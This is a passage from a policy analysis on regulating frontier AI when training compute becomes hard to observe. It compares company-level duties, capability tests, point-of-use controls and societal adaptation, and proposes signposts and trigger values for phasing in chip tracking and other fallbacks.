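| Projects that no method can find | Detected within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 88% | 96% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 79% |
| 40% | 53% | 59% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If every method an investigator uses has the same blind spot, covering 40% of cases, detection can never exceed 60%, however long the search continues. A government should therefore choose methods that fail for different reasons. Whistleblower awards, customs data and inspections make a better combination than three ways of questioning the same employees. Even these share a blind spot if inspectors visit only the sites that an informant has named.

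Adding methods also produces more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 2% of 1,000 lawful companies in a year, the three together would flag about 59 of them. Requiring two methods to agree before opening a case would reduce that to about one company, but it would cut the yearly chance of catching a real violator from 66% to 22%.

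## Regulating developers, models and uses without seeing their compute

A government can also regulate AI with rules that work even if nobody finds the training run. It can set requirements for companies based on their size, or for models based on the capabilities measured in tests. It can also control particular dangerous uses and prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway.

Two cases show how much each approach depends on seeing compute. In the first, a well-known company trains a frontier model across ten linked sites. In the second, a group unknown to regulators reaches a capability that was at the frontier two years earlier. Suppose the original model took 10^26 FLOP and cost $100 million. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three to six each year and hardware keeps getting cheaper, the group needs about 900 to 3,600 H100s for 90 days and $1.5 million to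 $6 million. It may not have to train anything, since open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in four to eight months.

### Duties that attach to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier rules should apply to large AI developers, not to particular models. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the last calendar year, or plans to this year. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory.

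Their main evidence against compute triggers is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Later that month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI had improved o1 through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Legislators could define training compute more broadly, but they would have to decide, for example, whether to count failed runs that a developer restarts from a saved copy, and each state might decide differently.

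Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that rules about individual models would miss. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method that a company failed to guard well. Or a company might have one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it, so that the danger comes from using them together. Requiring the company to report regularly on all its systems could cover the combination, and nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

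The number of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than the number of models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. They expect it would be easy to notice a firm dividing its spending among subsidiaries to avoid regulation, and the law already has tests for treating companies under common control as one.

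The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and it looks too high. At April 2026 rental prices, a 10^26 FLOP run costs $145–187 million, so a company that spent little on anything else could do five such runs in a year without being covered.

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both set heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. But this revenue test applies only to developers that have also crossed the compute threshold, so a company that reached the frontier with less compute would fall outside both laws, however high its revenue.

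Deleting the compute condition would leave a poor rule, because it would cover any large company that trained a modest general-purpose model and miss a laboratory that has billions from investors but no product to sell. Spending on AI research is a better measure, but officials would need access to developers' private accounts to check it.

Illinois is more useful as an example of registration. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 1, 2027. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Before final passage, the bill set the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, which is less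 than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue.

Company-level duties would work as well for the company with ten sites as for a company with one, but they would miss the unknown group, which spends less than 1% of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, California's legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

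### Duties triggered by measured capability

A capability trigger applies when a model reaches a set level on a test, such as a test of whether it can find and exploit software flaws without human help. It can cover a small model trained on a larger one's outputs, which a compute threshold would miss. Officials can also download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's cooperation.

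Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that capability triggers would work well yet. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and some of those properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brought new duties. A law could remove that choice by requiring every large developer to test its models, but it would then need a company-level rule to decide who must test. A capability trigger is therefore better as an addition to company duties than as a replacement for them.

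California and Illinois leave most of the testing to developers. Each large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

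Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year. The auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in the developer, reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the law. The Act does not make the auditor repeat the capability tests, so a developer that set its thresholds too high might still pass.

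In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI claims that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

Government testers would be more independent. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only if the developer agrees, and Ansari points out that no one can verify compliance if a developer stops cooperating. In the United States, ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases using unspecified criteria. If so, developers can't know in advance which test result would stop a release, and outsiders can't judge whether the tests are adequate.

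The Cato Institute considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks. It points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which lets the American securities industry help regulate itself under government supervision. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a similar body for AI. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to the supervising agency and then to federal court. Such a body could draw on the industry's expertise, but the industry might capture it. Publishing the tests and letting the supervising agency repeat some of them would reduce that risk.

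Testers can examine the ten-site company's finished model without knowing where the company trained it. They would miss the unknown group's model unless the group released it or someone reported it.

### Controls at the point of use

A company that hosts a model can restrict dangerous functions, such as detailed help with virology, to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check the customer before shipping. It does not need to know which AI model, if any, helped design the order.

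Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that a filter blocking a would-be bioterrorist's questions about viruses may also block students and scientists working on disease. Access checks reduce this problem by letting verified researchers through.

But access checks work only while the model stays on the company's servers. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after Meta offered it to researchers, and that Mistral, a French developer, releases some models without safeguards. The company with ten sites could check its users until it published or lost control of the model. After that, the unknown group could run its own copy and avoid the checks.

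DNA screening might still stop that group if it had to buy DNA from a company that screens. It would miss orders placed with companies that don't, and dangerous sequences that the screening system doesn't recognise. It also wouldn't prevent cyberattacks, which need no comparable purchase.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules on models. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required businesses to assess AI systems affecting people's access to jobs and services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. They add that users generally can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. These are good reasons not to make use rules the main form of frontier regulation, but much weaker reasons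 not to screen a particular product that a dangerous project needs.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Societal adaptation means reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: developers create a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Rules on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the last three.

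Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to its computers. Bernardi and colleagues suggest three kinds of response:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or more costly to attempt. The company could keep its employees' contact details private.
- **Defence** makes it less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to spot false emails and require a second employee's approval for access to sensitive files.
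- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The company could have put misleading documents among the real ones, so that a buyer could not trust what the criminal stole.

For attacks on infrastructure, they suggest measures such as AI-assisted cyber defence, backup systems and rapid repair plans. They offer these as examples and do not claim that any particular measure works well.

Bernardi and colleagues base their case for adaptation on the growing number of developers. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. Rules aimed at a fixed level of capability would eventually cover very small developers, perhaps even individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Rules that follow the frontier would cover fewer people but let older capabilities spread.

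Pilz and colleagues emphasize the delay between when a leading developer discovers a harmful capability and when it spreads to malicious or careless people. They want large developers to assess the effects of that spread and share the results with governments.

Suppose power companies need nine months to fix a type of software flaw that a new closed model can exploit. If an open-weight model catches up four to eight months after the closed model's release, the repairs come too late. If the developer warns the companies three months before release, they have seven to eleven months, which may be enough.

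SB 53 and SB 315 already give the state an early warning by requiring developers to summarize the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Both laws limit access to these summaries to officials who specifically need to know, so a government would need a separate way to warn the businesses that have to make repairs, such as power companies.

Adaptation can help whether the model belongs to the known company or the unknown group, because a fixed flaw stays fixed no matter who tries to exploit it. It helps much less where attackers have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to watch for capabilities that give attackers such an advantage and prepare ways to restrict their spread early. Restricting their spread would again require knowing who could reproduce them.

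### What each approach requires

California's law took effect about three months after it was enacted. Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin on January 1, 2028, 18 months after Pritzker signed the law. Federal rules could take longer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an OpenAI blueprint and a bipartisan draft bill, both from June 2026. The times in the last two rows below are rough judgements.

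| Approach | What officials must be able to see | What they would miss | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company duties | Accounts, ownership and affiliates | Small or undeclared developers | 3 to 18 months after enactment |
| Capability triggers | The model, with enough access to test it | Unreleased models of unknown developers; abilities the tests fail to reveal | 18 months for Illinois's audits; longer for common tests |
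| Point-of-use controls | The user or the order | Privately run models; suppliers that do not screen | Months for hosted models; years for worldwide DNA screening |
| Societal adaptation | The capability, before it spreads | Capabilities that first appear in secret; harms with no good defence | Months for software; years for infrastructure |

### Developers who hide

One objection to company duties and capability tests is that they fail against developers who hide their work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while progress depended on ever larger training runs, regulators could follow chips and energy to see which companies were scaling up. A rule based on company accounts gives regulators no comparable way to find an undeclared project.

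But compute rules also mainly reach developers who declare themselves. Ansari found that current laws rely on developers' own figures, and the American cluster-reporting proposal would have depended on owners to identify themselves.

This reply is right about the duties on developers now in force, but it understates what a government can learn from hardware. Researchers have located about 45% of the world's AI compute without a reporting law, although mostly at companies that weren't hiding it. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, a foreign data centre that won't provide information about its customers may be unable to buy American chips. A revenue or spending test puts no similar pressure on a developer that doesn't declare itself.

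A government that replaced compute thresholds with duties on companies would therefore lose little oversight of the leading firms, but it would still need chip and customer records to look for large undeclared projects. Those records would probably not reveal a group that downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on a few dozen chips. The government would have to rely on informants, DNA screening and defences already in place to counter that group.

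## Setting signposts, trigger values and the order of fallbacks

Some fallbacks take months to work and others take years, so a government has to start preparing them while it can still see most large clusters. Two planning methods help. In assumption-based planning, planners identify the assumptions a plan depends on and prepare for their failure. With adaptive policy pathways, they work out when each policy will stop meeting its goal and what should follow it.

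### Two methods for planning under uncertainty

Dewar and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described assumption-based planning in a 1993 report for the US Army. A planner lists the assumptions behind an existing plan and picks out those that are both load-bearing (the plan depends on them) and vulnerable (plausible events could overturn them). The planner then chooses signposts for monitoring these assumptions.

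The last two steps are shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of someone with a dinner date and an unreliable car, repairing the car is a shaping action and asking to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. For cluster rules, export checks that keep chips in well-documented data centres are shaping actions, and a chip register is a hedging action.

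At least one rule depends on each of the five claims behind the visibility assumption, but the claim that danger appears only at scale is the most vulnerable.

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a method for sequencing policies and tested it on Dutch water management. They call the conditions under which a policy no longer meets its objectives an adaptation tipping point. The policy's sell-by date is when those conditions arrive, which depends on how the future turns out. For the region around the IJsselmeer, a large lake, they estimated that the existing plan would last about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten.

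A pathways map shows which policies can follow one another. In one illustrative map, an option reaches its tipping point within about five years, so whoever chooses it soon has to change again. Lowering a cluster threshold is similarly short-lived, because if officials halved the size of the smallest site they looked for, better chips would cancel the gain in about 2.4 years.

Haasnoot and colleagues accept that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works, and they describe their case as simplified. Water managers have long records of slow changes, whereas large training runs over the internet have existed for only a few years. The methods are still useful here because they require a government to state in advance what would change its mind.

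### What to monitor

*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) judges a signpost by how closely it tracks the uncertainty that matters (relevance) and by whether it can be measured accurately and without much noise (observability). Planners often have to trade one for the other. For example, the share of compute whose workload is known to an authority is highly relevant, but the estimate ranges from 0% to 18%.

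| Signpost | Latest value, December 2026 | Source and updates | Error | Trigger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest decentralised run as a share of the largest frontier run | 0.1% of Grok 4; perhaps 0.01% of the current frontier | Lidin and colleagues, Epoch AI; irregular | About tenfold | 0.2% to begin legislation, 1.6% to begin tracking; calculated |
| Hardware for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 16 bits | 8,000 Rubin chips, 20–31 MW | Nvidia and Foxconn; each chip generation | Factor of 1.5 in power | 24 MW; calculated from a judgement |
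| Share of world compute observed | Site 45%, owner 44%, user 22%, workload 2% | Epoch AI for sites, every month or two; the rest need a yearly estimate | 30–78%, 27–78%, 7–55%, 0–18% | Site share below 30%; user share below 50% once companies must supply records; judgement |
| Share of a frontier model's training compute outside pre-training | No current figure; about 1% until 2024 | Epoch AI; irregular | Unknown | 50%; judgement |
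| Open-weight lag | 4 months in general ability, 6–7 in cyber skills | Epoch AI; every few months | Up to a factor of two | Below 9 months; judgement |
| Share of chips with verified location | Probably about 1% or less | Nvidia; no schedule | Unknown; company's own count | Below 60% a year after a worldwide rule begins; calculated |
| How violations surface | 2 of 5 known cases through official checks or tips | Court records and press; yearly count | 5–85% | Two large violations in a year found only by outsiders; judgement |

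As far as public reports show, Covenant-72B is still the largest published decentralised training run over the internet. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, a July 2026 opinion piece in Fair Observer by an advocate of decentralised training, still gave a 72-billion-parameter run as the record. The frontier figure is easier to keep current because Poleg's *Old/New* charts the largest estimated training run in Epoch AI's database. Poleg expects monthly updates, although later evidence can change the recent estimates.

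**Hardware for a fixed run.** Officials would probably not notice a site below some size, and the 10-megawatt level in the American export guidance is a reasonable guess at that size. Computing power per watt grows by about 34% a year, so a run that needs 24 megawatts (10 × 1.34^3) today would need only 10 in three years. If the replacement takes three years, the government has to decide by the time the run needs 24 megawatts. A run on Rubin chips needs 20 to 31 megawatts, so this trigger has either been reached or soon will be.

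A longer run would need even less power. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Over nine months, 2,700 Rubin chips drawing 7 to 10 megawatts could do 10^26 FLOP. It would therefore be sensible to treat the trigger as passed.

**Compute outside pre-training.** Epoch AI reports that final training runs account for a small fraction of developers' spending on research compute. For the Chinese company MiniMax, the share in 2025 was about 12% (90% interval: 6% to 24%) if its Hailuo models are left out of the final runs. This figure is a poor substitute for the signpost because the other 88% includes experiments that never became part of a model. The European Commission could get a better figure by asking developers to split the total they already have to calculate.

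Chip counts also miss improvements in how efficiently operators run models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The trigger value for **open-weight lag** is nine months, the time power companies needed for repairs in the earlier example. Both measured lags are already shorter than that, so a government that accepts the figure should be preparing defences now. Other sectors will have different repair times and should have different triggers.

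Official checks or tips exposed the Super Micro and Singapore cases, while outsiders' work or public allegations exposed the Megaspeed, Aperia and TSMC cases. Some of these cases may overlap, and all concern exports, not undeclared training. The trigger is a count of serious failures because five cases are far too few for a reliable percentage.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes environment signposts, which track outside changes, from performance signposts, which track whether a policy is meeting its goals. Decentralised training runs, hardware needs and the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones are environment signposts. These usually give earlier warning, but officials may be more convinced by a performance signpost such as evidence of undetected violations.

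Several signposts also depend on Epoch AI's estimates. Raso and colleagues warn that signposts with a common source can give a false sense of confirmation. For instance, if Epoch AI underestimated the compute of recent closed models, its estimates of both the gap between frontier and decentralised runs and the growth of frontier training would be wrong. A government should have its own staff check the estimates for at least the largest runs against company records.

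### Working backwards from the fallback

A trigger should leave enough time for the replacement to start working before the old rule fails. For the gap between decentralised and frontier runs, the calculation is:

gap at the trigger = gap at which the rule fails × r^L

Here r is the factor by which the gap shrinks each year, and L is the number of years the fallback needs. At the growth rates that Epoch AI reported for internet and frontier runs, r is 4. Suppose cluster rules fail when the gap reaches 1, meaning decentralised runs have fully caught up.

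Chip tracking needs about three years, one for officials to write the rule and two for new chips to reach 84% of the world's computing capacity. The gap shrinks fourfold each year, so the government has to decide when the gap is still 64-fold (4^3). A 1,000-fold gap would reach that point after two years and close after five.

Three years is optimistic because it depends on the legal power already existing and the rule covering new chips everywhere. The Chip Security Act was still a bill after 19 months and would cover only exported chips. The next table adds 18 months for legislation and another six for the delay before outsiders learn of a new run.

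| Yearly growth of internet runs | Gap shrinks each year by | Trigger, 3 years' notice | Trigger, 4.5 years | Trigger, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 4 | 64-fold | 512-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 14-fold | 2.8 | 22-fold | 103-fold | 172-fold |
| 10-fold | 2 | 8-fold | 23-fold | 32-fold |
| 5-fold | 1 (no change) | None | None | None |

At the fastest rate and with five years' notice, the trigger is a 1,024-fold gap. Covenant-72B was already about that far behind Grok 4. If Congress passed the necessary law now, the notice needed would fall to three and a half years and the trigger to a 128-fold gap, which would give the government another 18 months before it had to commit to the rest.

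But the fastest rate looks too high. Growth of twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B would have produced a run of about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, and no such run seems to have appeared. If none has, and frontier training has kept growing fivefold a year, the gap has widened to about 10,000-fold. The government should recalculate r whenever a larger run appears, because an error in the growth rate compounds over the notice period.

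The result also depends on the goal. If officials want to notice every run within a factor of ten of the frontier, they have to multiply each trigger gap by ten. If they want to notice every run above 10^25 FLOP, it is easier to work with the size of the run itself:

run size at the trigger = 10^25 FLOP ÷ (yearly growth)^L

With fivefold growth and three years' notice, the trigger is 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B used six times that much. It is too late to wait for a signpost for this goal, even at the slowest growth rate in the table. Epoch AI similarly concludes that training over the internet limits the scale of model that rules can affect if enforcement relies on large data centres. But a model that crosses a fixed threshold is not necessarily dangerous. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for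 2026.

### Matching each failure to a replacement

A government that responds to every warning with the same fallback will often choose one that doesn't help.

| What officials can no longer see | Suitable replacement | What would not help much |
|---|---|---|
| Sites, because training has spread to many small ones | Chip register with location checks; import and supplier records | More satellite searches |
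| Users, because of resellers, false ownership papers or split jobs | Combined provider records; supplier checks; tips and payment records | Location checks |
| Workloads, because training resembles ordinary use | Duties on the whole company; limits on total computing power | A lower threshold for pre-training |
| Dangerous models, because they need little compute | Capability tests, controls on use, and societal adaptation | Chip register or cluster reports |

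The remedy for lost sites depends on who is training the model. If one company links its own data centres, a government can add the sites together, as the November 2026 remote-access rule does. A training run over the internet has no single owner whose sites can be added together, so officials need to know about the individual chips.

If users become hard to identify, officials would learn more from combining several providers' records than from a chip register. Combining records should also take less time than tracking chips, because the providers already have the billing data.

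Lower compute needs are the hardest to deal with through hardware, because officials cannot follow up every group that has a few hundred chips.

Raso and colleagues explain that planners may leave two uncertainties mixed together if both lead to the same action, so not every cause needs its own signpost. For example, a drop in site coverage may come from smaller clusters or from researchers falling behind with their database. The government should demand records from owners in either case, so it can act before it knows the reason. A drop in the compute needed for a dangerous capability calls for a different action, so it needs its own measure.

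### One possible pathway

This order suits an American government whose main goal is to notice frontier training, with the spread of older capabilities as a second concern.

1. **Now: prepare defences.** The open-weight trigger has passed. Officials should arrange for developers' early warnings to reach the businesses that have to make repairs, and extend DNA screening.
2. **Now, or when Rubin clusters become common: require records.** The 10^26 FLOP run is close to its 24-megawatt trigger. The government should require the largest owners and providers to report their sites, chips and large customers, so that it no longer depends on recognising buildings.
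3. **When a decentralised run reaches 0.2% of the frontier: pass the remaining laws.** Congress would extend location verification to chips inside the United States, and diplomats would seek matching rules abroad.
4. **When it reaches 1.6%: begin full tracking.** Officials would enforce location checks on all new chips and enrol as many old ones as possible.
5. **When more than half of a frontier model's training compute falls outside pre-training: move the main duties to the company.** This step may come before the previous two, because it depends on a different signpost.
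6. **When officials have verified about 80% of chips: reconsider cluster reports.** Until then the two systems should run together.

The last step is what Haasnoot and colleagues (2018) call an opportunity tipping point, where conditions become good enough for a new action. The government can therefore treat a low share of verified chips as a warning that the fallback is late, and a high share as grounds to drop a rule whose burdens outweigh its benefits.

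Some hedges should start before any trigger is met, because they cost little or because the chance to adopt them will pass. The most urgent is recording the serial number and first buyer of every new advanced chip. Officials can decide later how often to check the chips, but they would struggle to reconstruct years of sales. Whistleblower awards could start 120 days after enactment, and providers could agree on a common reporting format without changing what they report. A state register of large developers, like the one Illinois will open in 2027, could be a starting point for company-level duties.

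Workload attestation should wait because the hardware is unfinished and checking what chips run is more intrusive than checking where they are. A government can still fund research now so that the option exists if officials can no longer see what workloads are running.

### False alarms and missed alarms

*Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* describes the basic choice. Adapting too early incurs unnecessary costs, and adapting too late leads to avoidable damage. If p is the chance that the fallback will be needed before it could be built later, a government should start when:

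p > cost of starting unnecessarily ÷ avoidable damage from starting late

If an unnecessary tracking system costs $100 million and a late one would allow $1 billion of damage, the government should start once p exceeds 10%. Both sums are illustrative, and people will disagree most about the damage. But the formula shows why a register should have an early trigger, while a worldwide licensing system for chips should have a much later one.

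Officials could reduce false alarms by waiting for two readings in a row. With yearly data, that adds a year to the notice period, so a 64-fold trigger would have to rise to 256-fold. Confirming a reading with a different kind of evidence, such as chip purchases, is usually better. If two estimates of the gap disagree, officials should use the smaller one to decide on cheap preparations and wait for better evidence before taking expensive steps.

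Old data can cause missed alarms. Epoch AI says it last updated its database of more than 500 GPU clusters in March 2026, while it has updated its database of the largest data centres much more often. Every trigger should set a maximum age for the data, after which officials treat the signpost as unknown and look for another source.

### Measures that developers can influence

A start-up looking for investors may exaggerate the size of a run, while a company that wants to avoid a legal duty may report a low estimate or publish nothing.

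The decentralised model with the most parameters is not necessarily the one trained with the most compute. When Covenant-72B appeared, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, and called it the largest decentralised model on record. It has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but training a model of that size on 100 billion tokens would take about 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a seventh of what Covenant-72B used. 0G Labs also said it would retrain the model publicly and release the results, which would let outsiders check the claim.

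The signpost should count FLOP, and officials should accept a claimed record training run only if they know both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They should measure the open-weight lag with private tests, which are harder to prepare for than public ones. To verify where chips are, an auditor should check a sample of those that Nvidia counts. Most of these measures will miss a developer that publishes nothing, so if a well-funded group publishes nothing for a long time, that is a reason to look at its chip purchases.

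### Agencies that ignore a trigger

A trigger is useless if nobody has to respond to it. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers in 1940 who dismiss out of hand the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii.

The Dutch Delta Programme, which prepares the country for floods and droughts, assigned a Signal Group of ten experts to watch for changes. It names who collects the data for each signpost. In their 2018 paper, Haasnoot and colleagues add "institutional connectivity" to the usual tests of a signpost, meaning that it must fit how the responsible organisation makes decisions. Some participants doubted that the programme needed the extra monitoring. Signs of faster sea-level rise had led to more research but had not yet changed the plan. That may have been the right response, but an agency could also use research to put off a decision indefinitely.

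American AI policy has a weaker structure. California's legislature, for instance, can ignore the updates that the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year.

A law could make a trigger harder to ignore by naming the agency that publishes each value and setting a deadline of perhaps 90 days for a response. After that, the prepared step would take effect unless the agency published its reasons for refusing. This would work well for modest steps, such as requiring records from more companies, but would be too rigid for expensive or intrusive ones, where a mistaken estimate could impose a large burden. Congress should vote on those. The body that measures the signposts should be separate from BIS, which would otherwise be reporting on the failure of its own rules.
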